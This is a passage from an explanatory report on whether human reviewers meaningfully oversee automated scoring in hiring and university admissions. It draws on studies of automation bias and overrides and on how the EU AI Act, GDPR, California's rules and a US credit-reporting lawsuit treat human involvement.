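Alsayed's full method referred 15% of cases to a person in the final test. At that rate, it would refer about 180 of Purdue's 1,200 applicants. A full review with GRADE took about 20 minutes, so reviewing them would take 60 hours. The scores-only method would refer about 340 people and take 115 hours. Calls to referees would add more time in either case. By comparison, Purdue's coordinator spent four hours on the whole review.

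Some referrals would also be unnecessary. Castleman and colleagues let language models abstain when comparing two résumés. When a model failed to choose a clearly stronger candidate, it had usually abstained rather than picked the weaker one. For the median model, abstentions made up 93% of these failures. Needless abstentions were about 10 percentage points more common on real résumés than on invented ones. Some models abstained too rarely when candidates were equally qualified. In such comparisons for software jobs, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, abstained only 18% of the time, compared with 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

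A programme with too few reviewers can cap the number of referrals and send only the least certain cases, an approach Hendrickx and colleagues also describe. But the number of staff then determines how certain a case must be for the software to decide it without a reviewer, regardless of how much a mistake would harm the applicant.

GRADE's users reduced the work without leaving any file entirely to the software. In 2013 it sorted 588 applicants into 27 likely admissions, 148 possible ones and 413 likely rejections. At first, reviewers had to read only the middle group in full. For the others, they checked GRADE's score, which took about a fifth as long, and did a full review if they disagreed with it. Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that the whole process took 145 hours instead of 549. The university stopped using GRADE in 2020, after critics objected that it could perpetuate the committee's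 biases. The university said the system had become too difficult to maintain.

Two people used to score each admissions essay at Virginia Tech. Since autumn 2025, one person and an AI model have scored each essay, and a second person reads it if their scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale (Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025)). Applicants write four short essays each, as Fortune (2025) reports, and the university received 57,622 first-year applications in the previous cycle. Two readers per essay would mean about 461,000 readings. If a fifth of the essays needed a second reader, staff would do about 277,000. However, the first reader and the AI may both give a well-written false story a high score, and then no second person would read it.

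### Delays for applicants with unusual histories

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to abstain. A case can be ambiguous because similar past cases had different outcomes, or it can be novel because the training data contain few cases like it. An applicant with average grades from a familiar university may be ambiguous, while someone who spent ten years as a nurse before learning to program may be novel.

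Many common models, including the logistic regression used in GRADE, can recognise ambiguity but not novelty. If an applicant came from a university that was not in its data, GRADE used the average admission rate for universities with no more than two past applicants. That average gives the committee almost no information about the applicant's own university. The department therefore told reviewers to watch for unusual home institutions when they checked GRADE's scores.

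Software that does recognise novelty will refer applicants with unusual histories more often. Suppose a programme has 900 applicants with ordinary histories and 100 with unusual ones, and the software refers 10% of the first group and half of the second. The unusual applicants are a tenth of the pool but 50 of the 140 people waiting for a reviewer. If staff can review ten cases each working day, the last applicants will wait almost three weeks for a decision that most others got immediately.

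In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in consumer credit, where people from under-represented groups are more likely to get uncertain predictions and so to face manual review and longer waits. They would rather show the reviewer every prediction, with a warning when it is uncertain, than withhold the uncertain ones. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether this leads to better decisions.

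A wait may be worthwhile for an applicant with an overseas degree if someone uses the time to ask the university what its grades mean. It is much less useful if another person only reads the same file. If the programme makes offers on a rolling basis, the places may run out before a reviewer reaches the referred cases. The programme can avoid this by holding all its offers until the reviewers have finished.

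## Whether reviewers notice wrong scores and improve on right ones

A reviewer who can change scores may still leave a wrong one in place. This is automation bias if they do so because they trust the software over other evidence they have. They may also override a score that was right. Human review improves on the software only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

### Two scores for the same applicant

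Lee, Alvero and colleagues ran the largest test in admissions at a highly selective US university in the 2021–22 cycle. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), they describe randomly varying the scores that admissions officers saw beside 19,545 applications. Some of them also wrote the 2023 study of admission predictions.

They built two models with the same method and the same kinds of data. One was trained on a single year of past applications, and the other on that year and the year before it. Each scored applicants from 1 to 10, according to which tenth of the pool they fell in. The models were about equally accurate. Given one applicant the university had admitted and one it had rejected, the models ranked the admitted one higher 87% and 88% of the time.

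The two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73.2% of the pool, and those scores differed by about two points on average. The officers saw only one of the two scores for each applicant, chosen at random, and did not know which model had produced it. Because the choice was random, the researchers could measure the effect of a higher score without making up a low one for anybody.

The university admitted 5.44% of all applicants. Among those with two different scores, it admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The estimated effect is 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), with a 95% range from about −0.2 to 1.1. If the choice of score made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in five. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw.

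The result rules out a large effect, but even an effect of one percentage point would matter here. It would raise the chance of admission from 4% to 5%, giving a quarter more places to applicants who happened to be scored by the model that gave higher scores.

The researchers also checked whether officers responded more when the two scores were further apart, and found no consistent pattern. When the scores differed by three points, the university admitted about 4.0% of applicants shown with the higher score and 1.6% of those shown with the lower. When they differed by five, the figures were about 0.4% and 4.7%, so the lower score appeared to help. (The paper's table prints some of these differences with the wrong sign.) At least one of the two results is probably chance, because no sensible way of using a score would produce both, and only 462 applicants had a gap of five. Among the 3,561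 applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model, and who were much more likely to be admitted, the average effect was again too small to distinguish from zero.

### Independence or neglect

Officers who judge each application for themselves would produce this result, and so would officers who never look at the score. If one model gives an applicant an 8 and the other a 5, an officer who forms an independent view from the essays and letters would reach the same decision with either score, as would an officer who ignores it.

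The difference matters because the university introduced the scores partly to stop officers from overlooking strong applicants. An independent officer who sees a 9 on an application they were about to reject may reread it, find nothing new and reject it anyway. An officer who neglects the score won't reread the application, so a correct score can't help an applicant they have misjudged.

Lee and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that officers gave the score real weight but treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same. Their data cannot separate these explanations. Admission rates rose steadily with the score shown, but they would have done so even if nobody had looked at it, because the officers' decisions and the models' scores were based on many of the same grades and activities.

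The officers were experienced and had evidence that the models lacked, including recommendation letters. The university told them to treat the score as a rough guide and never used it as a cutoff. Lee and colleagues think these conditions may explain the result, but the experiment could not test that because every officer worked under the same conditions.

The study also did not test whether officers catch errors, because both scores were reasonable predictions of what the university would decide and neither rested on a misread transcript or a false claim. An admissions office could learn more by having officers record a provisional decision before they see the score, then tracking how often they reread the application because of the score and what they change.

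### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how staff respond to scores that are actually wrong. Staff at the county's hotline for possible child abuse and neglect decide which calls to "screen in" for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them software that rates each case's risk from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros in place of the true values, so the software had shown staff some wrong scores.

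De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Most of the scores staff saw were right or nearly right. Among cases shown with scores of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. The two rates would have been equal if staff had just followed the score on the screen.

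The extra investigations also seem to have been worthwhile. Among the screened-in cases in that band, more than half of those whose scores were too low received services, compared with 15% of the others. A social worker who had visited the family decided whether to provide them.

Besides seeing the score, the staff had heard the call and could open the county's own records, which still held the correct values. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. Someone who saw a history of earlier cases in the records could decide to investigate without realising that the software had counted that history as zero and that the score was therefore wrong.

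The hotline data include decisions from before the software arrived, so they also help answer the question the admissions experiment leaves open. Before the software, staff screened in 58% of the cases it would have placed in its highest-risk group. Afterwards they screened in 71% of such cases, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. So staff used the scores but still departed from many of the wrong ones.

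Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. They needed a supervisor's approval to turn away a case in the highest-risk group. They screened in for investigation 66% of the cases the software put in that group, and 57% of those it had put there by mistake. At lower scores, overestimates made no clear difference to what staff did.

One likely reason is that missing a child in danger is far worse than making an unnecessary visit. Recruiters have almost the opposite incentive. If they advance someone unsuitable, a colleague will probably notice at the interview, but if they reject someone good, nobody finds out. They may therefore be more careful about scores that are too high than about those that are too low, which cause wrongful rejections.

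### Managers who overrode a job test

Hiring managers also learn things from interviewing applicants that a test does not measure. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examines how well they use that knowledge. The data came from 15 firms hiring for similar low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills and personality, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

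The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, a narrow measure but an important one for these firms. Half of the workers left within 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training. New hires stayed about 25% longer after a workplace introduced the test, so the test itself was useful.

To measure how often a manager overrode the test, Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time the manager hired someone over an applicant with a better colour. They divided the number of exceptions by the most possible for the same applicants and jobs. Suppose there are five green and five yellow applicants for two jobs. A manager who hires two yellows passes over five greens for each, making ten exceptions, the most possible. A manager who hires one of each passes over four greens for the one yellow, so the rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Across the firms, the average rate was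 22%.

Managers who overrode the test more often made hires who left sooner. Among managers at the same workplace with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with stays that were 6% to 7% shorter. This suggests that managers did not override the test only when they knew better, because then their hires should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires. The researchers estimate that a firm whose managers were all at the 10th percentile for exceptions would keep its workers about 15% longer than one whose managers were all at the 90th.

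Some managers may have had only weak greens to choose from. To test this, the researchers compared applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and hired later with the lower-scored applicants hired ahead of them. Greens stayed about 14% longer, and yellows about 12% longer, than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that gap could be due to chance. Managers also did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher output. Where firms recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people.

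The data do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be yellow applicants whom a manager hired after green applicants had turned the job down. The pattern held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes that explanation less likely. But the researchers did not randomly assign how often managers made exceptions, so managers who made many may have differed in other ways.

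These findings are averages, and some of the overrides were surely right. The jobs were also simple, and Hoffman and colleagues expect a manager's own judgement to be worth more in skilled work. The managers did not usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Still, they had met the applicants and could have learned a decisive fact like Meehl's broken leg. Meeting someone evidently gives a manager many impressions that seem as informative as such a fact but are less so.

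### Following biased recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence of automation bias in hiring from an online experiment with 528 people in the US. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview from each set of five invented candidates. Two of the candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally well qualified. The fifth had a résumé written for a different job. Some sets included recommendations that appeared to come from an AI but that the researchers had designed to favour one racial group.

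For well-paid jobs, participants who saw no AI recommendations chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time. That share rose to 75% when the AI favoured white candidates in 74% of cases, and to 90% when it recommended only white candidates. It fell to 9% when the AI recommended only non-white candidates.

Distrusting the AI did not reliably protect participants from its bias. Even those who rated its recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when it recommended only candidates of other races. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that people may notice such bias, but not enough to cancel it out. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand seemed to change some choices by about 13 points, but no individual comparison was statistically clear.

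The design made following the AI unusually easy. Because the four qualified candidates were equally good, nothing in their résumés could show that a recommendation was wrong. Participants had to leave one of them out, and following the AI's advice was as reasonable as any other way to choose. They also got the same pay whatever they chose. Some were barely reading, and the researchers dropped the 345 of 2,300 trials in which participants picked the candidate with the wrong résumé. The experiment shows that a biased system can make the decisions of people without strong views just as biased, but it didn't test whether recruiters would follow the system against clear evidence.

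Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers had first asked 528 members of the public to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and to play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals then chose one person from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to, and earned more if that person had done more sums or repaid more.

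Some professionals made their choices alone, and others had advice from one of two AI models, which they could override. The "fair" model ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" one used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the professionals that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but the professionals followed it just as often as the fair one.

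In a conference summary, Gaudeul and colleagues reported that the professionals' choices matched the AI's recommendations 55% of the time. With two people in each pair, a coin toss would match about half the time, so the professionals were hardly following the recommendations. But they failed to be more sceptical of the model that discriminated than of the fair one. They also overrode the fair model when it conflicted with their own preferences, and that model reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

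As in the American experiment, the professionals had no more information about the applicants than the generic AI had, so they had no factual basis for a better prediction. They could reject its use of gender on principle, but their pay depended on the applicants' performance, not on fairness. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own views about fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

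Recruiters doing their normal work seem to do better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examined 58,765 searches at Jobindex, a Danish job portal and recruitment agency where Kaya works. Jobindex's software suggests candidates for each job, and recruiters can use or skip this list before searching the CV database themselves. On average, recruiters looked at 106 CVs per job and contacted 23 people.

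The researchers compared how often the software and the recruiters chose equally qualified men and women. The recruiters' choices were more balanced than the software's list. The most balanced choices came from recruiters who reviewed the list and then searched for more people. Choices also became more balanced as recruiters considered candidates more carefully.

The site hides candidates' names, photographs and gender, so recruiters were probably not trying to correct the gender balance. It may have improved simply because they searched in ways the software did not. However, they chose when to use the list, often according to the type of job, which could explain part of the difference. The study also measures only gender balance, not whether the recruiters found the best candidates.

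Better software may make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when both had a better AI. Dell'Acqua compared this to falling asleep at the wheel. A reviewer who has seen two hundred correct scores in a row has little reason to check the next one, and may miss an error they would have caught if errors were common.

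### What overrides might cost in Danish admissions

Danish universities rank most applicants by their school grades. Applicants can also ask staff to assess them, and staff rank these applicants separately for a second set of places. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) compared both rankings with models that used applicants' individual grades to predict who would finish the degree.

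Given one student who finished and one who did not, average grades and the choice of programme ranked the two correctly up to 64.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did so 68.5% of the time, and a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, 69.6%. Logistic regression therefore achieved most of the transformer's improvement over grades and programme choice.

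The researchers then considered what would happen if every programme had to cut its intake by a tenth, the overall reduction required by a recent Danish policy. A good ranking would cut students who were going to drop out anyway. Among students admitted through staff assessment, the completion rate was at least 6.5 percentage points lower for the tenth that the models would have cut than for the tenth that staff had ranked lowest.

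This comparison is somewhat unfair to the staff because it includes only students admitted through their ranking, which can hide some of the ranking's value, as with MATS's coding test. The staff may also have been looking for qualities other than the ability to finish. Students admitted this way graduated more often than those admitted on grades, despite having lower grades, but Nielsen and colleagues cite research that attributes this mainly to the kind of people who ask for an assessment.

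The study estimates that using the logistic regression to choose whom to cut would bring the government $86 million more a year than the current rankings, mostly because graduates earn more and pay more tax. Letting people override the model would make the selection less accurate and reduce this gain by $15.6 million. On these figures, Denmark could allow overrides and still keep over 80% of the gain.

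The $15.6 million is a projection, since nobody in the study overrode the models' predictions. The models used only grades, so a reviewer might improve a prediction by learning that an applicant's grades fell during a long illness and that the applicant has since recovered. The actual cost of overrides depends on how often reviewers have such information, and overrides could even save money.

Choosing a more accurate model could make oversight harder. Using the transformer instead of the logistic regression would lead to 136 more graduates a year, worth another $31 million. But a reviewer can see how a logistic regression weighs each grade, while existing methods for explaining a transformer's predictions can give inconsistent results. A reviewer working with a transformer may therefore give an applicant extra credit for grades the model has already counted.

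Overrides also affect other applicants. Suppose a programme has 100 places and a reviewer moves someone from 120th to 60th. The applicant who was 100th drops to 101st and loses their place. The reviewer has studied the first applicant's file but may never have opened the second's. A fair review would compare the two applicants. Hoffman and colleagues did something close to this when they followed the applicants whom managers had passed over.

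### Knowledge, time and a reason to check

These studies seem to conflict, but the reviewers in them had very different evidence and incentives.

| Study | Evidence beyond the score | Reason to use it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Recommendation letters and other context | Professional duty; the score was only a guide | The choice of score made little difference |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | The call and the correct records | A child's safety | Staff caught many scores that were too low, fewer that were too high |
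| Hoffman and colleagues | Interviews and résumés | Weak, as managers did not usually supervise their hires | More overrides went with shorter stays |
| Wilson and colleagues | Nothing that separated the qualified candidates | Weak, as pay was fixed | Participants followed biased advice closely |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Nothing the generic AI lacked | Pay for performance, not fairness | Professionals followed biased and fair advice equally often |

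Reviewers did best at the hotline, where they had strong evidence of their own and a serious reason to look at it. The hiring managers also had more information, but it was not enough, and they may have learned little from interviews about who would stay. Extra information can also bring in prejudice. Lee and colleagues cite a study which found that Kentucky judges overrode bail recommendations to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. They also cite a randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University, in which about two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on facts the algorithm did not have.

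The table can't show which condition matters most, because the studies also differ in the task, the country and the measure of success. An experiment would have to vary the conditions separately, for instance by giving one group of reviewers a referee's answer, another group more time, and a third group both.

How much time reviewers have probably matters a great deal. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely too much on software, and having to answer for a decision made them rely on it less. Participants in the American résumé experiment had 48 seconds per candidate. Purdue's coordinator had an average of 12 seconds per applicant, though the quoted excerpts helped. Reviewers working that fast can override a score but will rarely find a reason to.

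The more accurate the software is, the more selective reviewers need to be about overriding it. Let e be the share of scores that are wrong, c the share of wrong scores that reviewers correct, and s the share of right scores that they make wrong. If all mistakes are equally bad, overrides help on balance when ce is greater than s(1 − e).

Suppose the software is wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants. Reviewers who correct 60% of the errors fix 60 decisions. If they also override 10% of the 900 correct scores, they introduce 90 new errors, and the programme makes 30 more wrong decisions than it would without them. They reduce the total number of errors only if they override fewer than 6.7% of the correct scores. If the software were wrong about 300 applicants, the same reviewers would fix 180 decisions and introduce 70 errors. Reviewers who improve decisions when the software is poor can therefore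 make them worse when it is good.

Most programmes know neither c nor s. They could estimate both by mixing invented applications into the reviewers' queue, some with correct scores and some with errors that a phone call or a look at the transcript would expose. Reviewers would need to know about the tests, but not which applications are invented. If reviewers correct few of the errors, the programme should give them more time or better evidence. If they spoil many correct scores, it should ask them to name a new fact before they override a score.

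## What the law asks of a human reviewer

The EU's AI Act requires that a reviewer be able to change a result. European data protection law and California's privacy rules have special provisions for decisions made without real human involvement, so an employer may avoid those provisions entirely by adding a reviewer. An employer could test its reviewers by counting how many wrong scores they correct, but the main laws on automated screening do not require this.

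### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act treats software as high-risk if it is meant to filter job applications, evaluate candidates or decide who gets into a school or university. Some systems with little influence on the outcome are exempt, but systems that profile people never are, and scoring applicants is a form of profiling.

Article 14 governs how the maker designs the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse" a result. They need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so makers have some room to decide how much is enough.

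The employer or university that uses the system has its own duties, which are listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They include choosing overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative, but a CV full of invented projects can meet both requirements.

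Neither article sets a minimum review time for each case or requires overseers to check an applicant's claims against outside evidence. The Act does require verification when software identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical trait. Under Article 14, the user generally may not act on the identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and admissions systems, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Even after that date, most systems already on the market will be exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

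### When the score is the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

There are three exceptions, for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the applicant ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to draw up a shortlist automatically. (In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in a separate bill,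 to allow the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.)

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by buying a score from another company and having an employee sign the refusal. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had turned someone down after receiving information from SCHUFA. When the person asked the agency about the score, SCHUFA disclosed it and outlined its method but kept the details secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

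The court held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability about a person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time, so the score had a significant effect. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, borrowers would also have no way to get an explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have to explain it. The court concluded that calculating a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

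The same reasoning should apply to a company that sells candidate scores to employers, since hiring someone means making a contract with them. But the court did not specify how much weight a score must carry. An employer that reads every application closely and usually agrees with the score could argue that it has not drawn strongly on the score.

### California's definition of human involvement

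California's privacy regulator defines human involvement in more detail. Its rules on automated decision-making took effect on 1 January 2026 and apply to significant decisions, including hiring and admissions. Businesses that already use the technology for such decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover only for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so most universities and non-profit fellowship programmes are exempt.

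A system falls under the rules if the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

An override button therefore isn't enough, because the reviewer also has to analyse other information. The rule is less clear about how far the reviewer has to look. The rest of the application and what a referee would say by phone are plainly relevant, but the rule does not explicitly require anyone to collect new evidence.

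An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human decision, such as a score that the reviewer mainly relied on, which was close to the SCHUFA test. The regulator dropped the "key factor" wording in 2025, so the rules do not cover a system if the reviewer analyses the whole file and then gives the score most of the weight.

A covered business must tell applicants about the tool before using it, explain on request how the tool reached a result, and let them opt out. It can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. It can also refuse in hiring and admissions if it uses the tool only to assess how well someone would do in the job or course, provided the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

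### Three hundred approvals an hour

Suppose a company hires in both California and the EU. Its software ranks applicants, and a reviewer approves 300 rankings an hour, which allows 12 seconds per applicant. The company rejects applicants ranked below the cutoff once the reviewer approves their rankings. The reviewer has an override button and permission to use it, but has never used it.

An hour without overrides is normal, but a week without any suggests that the reviewer catches almost nothing, unless the software makes almost no mistakes. Suppose 1% of the rankings contain an error that a careful look at the file would expose, and the reviewer catches one in ten of these errors. An hour's work would include three of them, and the reviewer would miss all three 73% of the time. A 40-hour week would include 120, and the chance of missing them all is about three in a million.

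The table compares this reviewer with one who spends five minutes reading each application and usually follows the score.

| Law | 12 seconds, never overrides | Five minutes, usually follows the score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Covered; oversight looks inadequate but no fixed standard settles it | Covered; oversight is easier to defend |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably a solely automated decision | Depends on how strongly the decision draws on the score |
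| California's rules | Automated, so applicants get notice and other rights | Human involvement, so the rules do not apply |

The GDPR result in the first column follows from the 2018 guidelines, which advise that an employer cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Someone who routinely applies automatic results without influencing them does not count as human involvement under those guidelines. In California, the first reviewer fails because 12 seconds is too short to analyse the output and the rest of the file, whatever authority the reviewer has.

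Under the AI Act, the software's maker could point to the button as proof that people can reverse a result. The employer's position is weaker because a regulator could argue that a reviewer with 12 seconds per case lacks the "necessary support", though the Act does not define that phrase. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked to document their oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

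The second reviewer spends 25 times as long on each applicant as the first, but neither has contacted anyone who could confirm that an applicant led a project.

### Rights to see and dispute a score

The applicant is often the person most likely to notice an error, as with the misread medical school grades. Under the GDPR, people can ask for a copy of the data an organisation holds about them and have inaccurate data corrected. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that people in her position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that giving them only a formula is not enough.

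Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people who believe that a high-risk system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights also have a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, expects this to add little to the equivalent right in the GDPR. It may help someone whose case fell outside Article 22 of the GDPR because it involved a human decision. Article 86 has not been postponed, but the rules that define high-risk systems have, so it is unclear whether applicants can rely on it before December 2027.

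In the United States, two job seekers are claiming similar rights under a 1970 law. Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) is against Eightfold, whose software scores candidates from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal through Eightfold's system and got no interview. The complaint alleges that employers typically look only at highly ranked candidates and often discard the other applications unread.

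The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports that others use as a factor in decisions such as granting credit or hiring. If Eightfold's scores are reports of this kind, employers must get each applicant's permission before obtaining one, and must send the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. Eightfold would have to follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible and investigate any fact that an applicant disputed.

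These rights would still apply if a careful person reviewed every score, because the report only has to be *a* factor in the decision. Under Article 22 and California's rules, by contrast, enough human involvement can remove the special protections.

The case depends largely on where Eightfold's information comes from. Kistler and Bhaumik say its privacy policy describes building profiles with data from LinkedIn, GitHub and other outside sources. In its motion to dismiss, Eightfold argued that it only makes software that employers use to analyse information provided by applicants (summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). It denies compiling dossiers from third-party sources. The complaint also relies on 2024 guidance from the federal consumer finance regulator on algorithmic hiring scores. The regulator withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the statute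 did not change.

The applicants sued in a California state court in January 2026, and the case then moved to federal court (Akin, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). Eightfold filed its final brief in support of dismissal in July (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). There is no public sign of a ruling since then, and in October Mills still described the suit as a test of whether the law applies (*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, 2026). *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), a TechTarget opinion article, argues that legislators should settle the question instead of judges.

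Even if the applicants win, some parts of a score will be hard to dispute. An applicant can use a payslip to show that their profile lists the wrong employer. But according to the complaint, Eightfold's score also includes "hireability", the likelihood that a candidate would join a company like the one that is hiring, and no document can prove that prediction wrong. The Act also doesn't require a reporting agency to disclose "risk scores or predictors" when a person asks for their file, so an applicant might see the score only if the employer sent a copy before rejecting them.

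### False claims that help the applicant

Applicants dispute errors that hurt them. Suppose wrong facts lead a system to score 30 applicants too low and another 30 too high. If half of those scored too low get their records corrected, 45 wrong scores remain, and two-thirds of them favour the applicant.

In the first section's example, a programme that chose fifty people at random from the hundred who wrote "I led the project" would, on average, take twenty who had only assisted. None of those twenty has any reason to ask for a correction. The thirty real leaders who missed out could each request their own file and a full explanation, and find nothing wrong with either. They have no general right to see the files of those chosen.

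Some duties apply even if nobody complains. Under the GDPR, organisations must take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate for the purpose they use it for, whether an error helps or harms the person. But if a file records only that an applicant *claims* to have led a project, the record is accurate even when the claim is false. If the software records the false claim as fact, for instance by listing the applicant's leadership as proven, the record is inaccurate and a regulator could object. The regulator would first have to find out, though, and nobody involved is likely to complain. The duty of accuracy in the American law has the same practical weakness.

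An employer that wants to catch such claims has to check them on its own initiative. In the United States, if it pays an outside company to question referees, the credit-reporting law will usually apply to the company's report. The employer would then have to show applicants the report before rejecting them because of it. This would help the six real leaders in the example whose referees did not back them, because they could dispute the answer or suggest someone else who was there. If the programme telephones the referees itself, that law does not give applicants this chance.

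### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The reviewer with 12 seconds per applicant is in this position. If the company wrongly rejects someone, it can say that a trained employee with an override button approved the decision, even though the company set the pace.

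After examining 41 policies that call for human oversight, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. Green also argued that the promise of oversight makes faulty software easier to adopt and shifts responsibility away from the agencies and companies that chose it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint, that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

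Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it does not make the reviewer responsible. RTR, the Austrian regulator for broadcasting and telecommunications, explains that the system's maker must build in the means of oversight and the organisation using the system must assign suitable people to oversee it. An employer that gives its reviewer 12 seconds per case may be breaking its own duty to provide support. The employer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and if these record the time of each approval, they will show how fast the reviewer had to work. The law firm Steptoe notes that anyone with grounds to think the Act has been infringed can complain to the authorities, so the reviewer could do so too.

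This is a good answer on legal liability, but it does not stop an employer from disciplining the reviewer for an error. It also depends on regulators investigating how people work, since regulators who inspected only the software would find a working override button. Green would instead require organisations to show that people can do the oversight before relying on them. An employer could do this by running the test with invented applications at the planned speed. If the reviewer missed most of the planted errors at 300 applications an hour, the employer would have to slow the work or stop counting the approvals as oversight.
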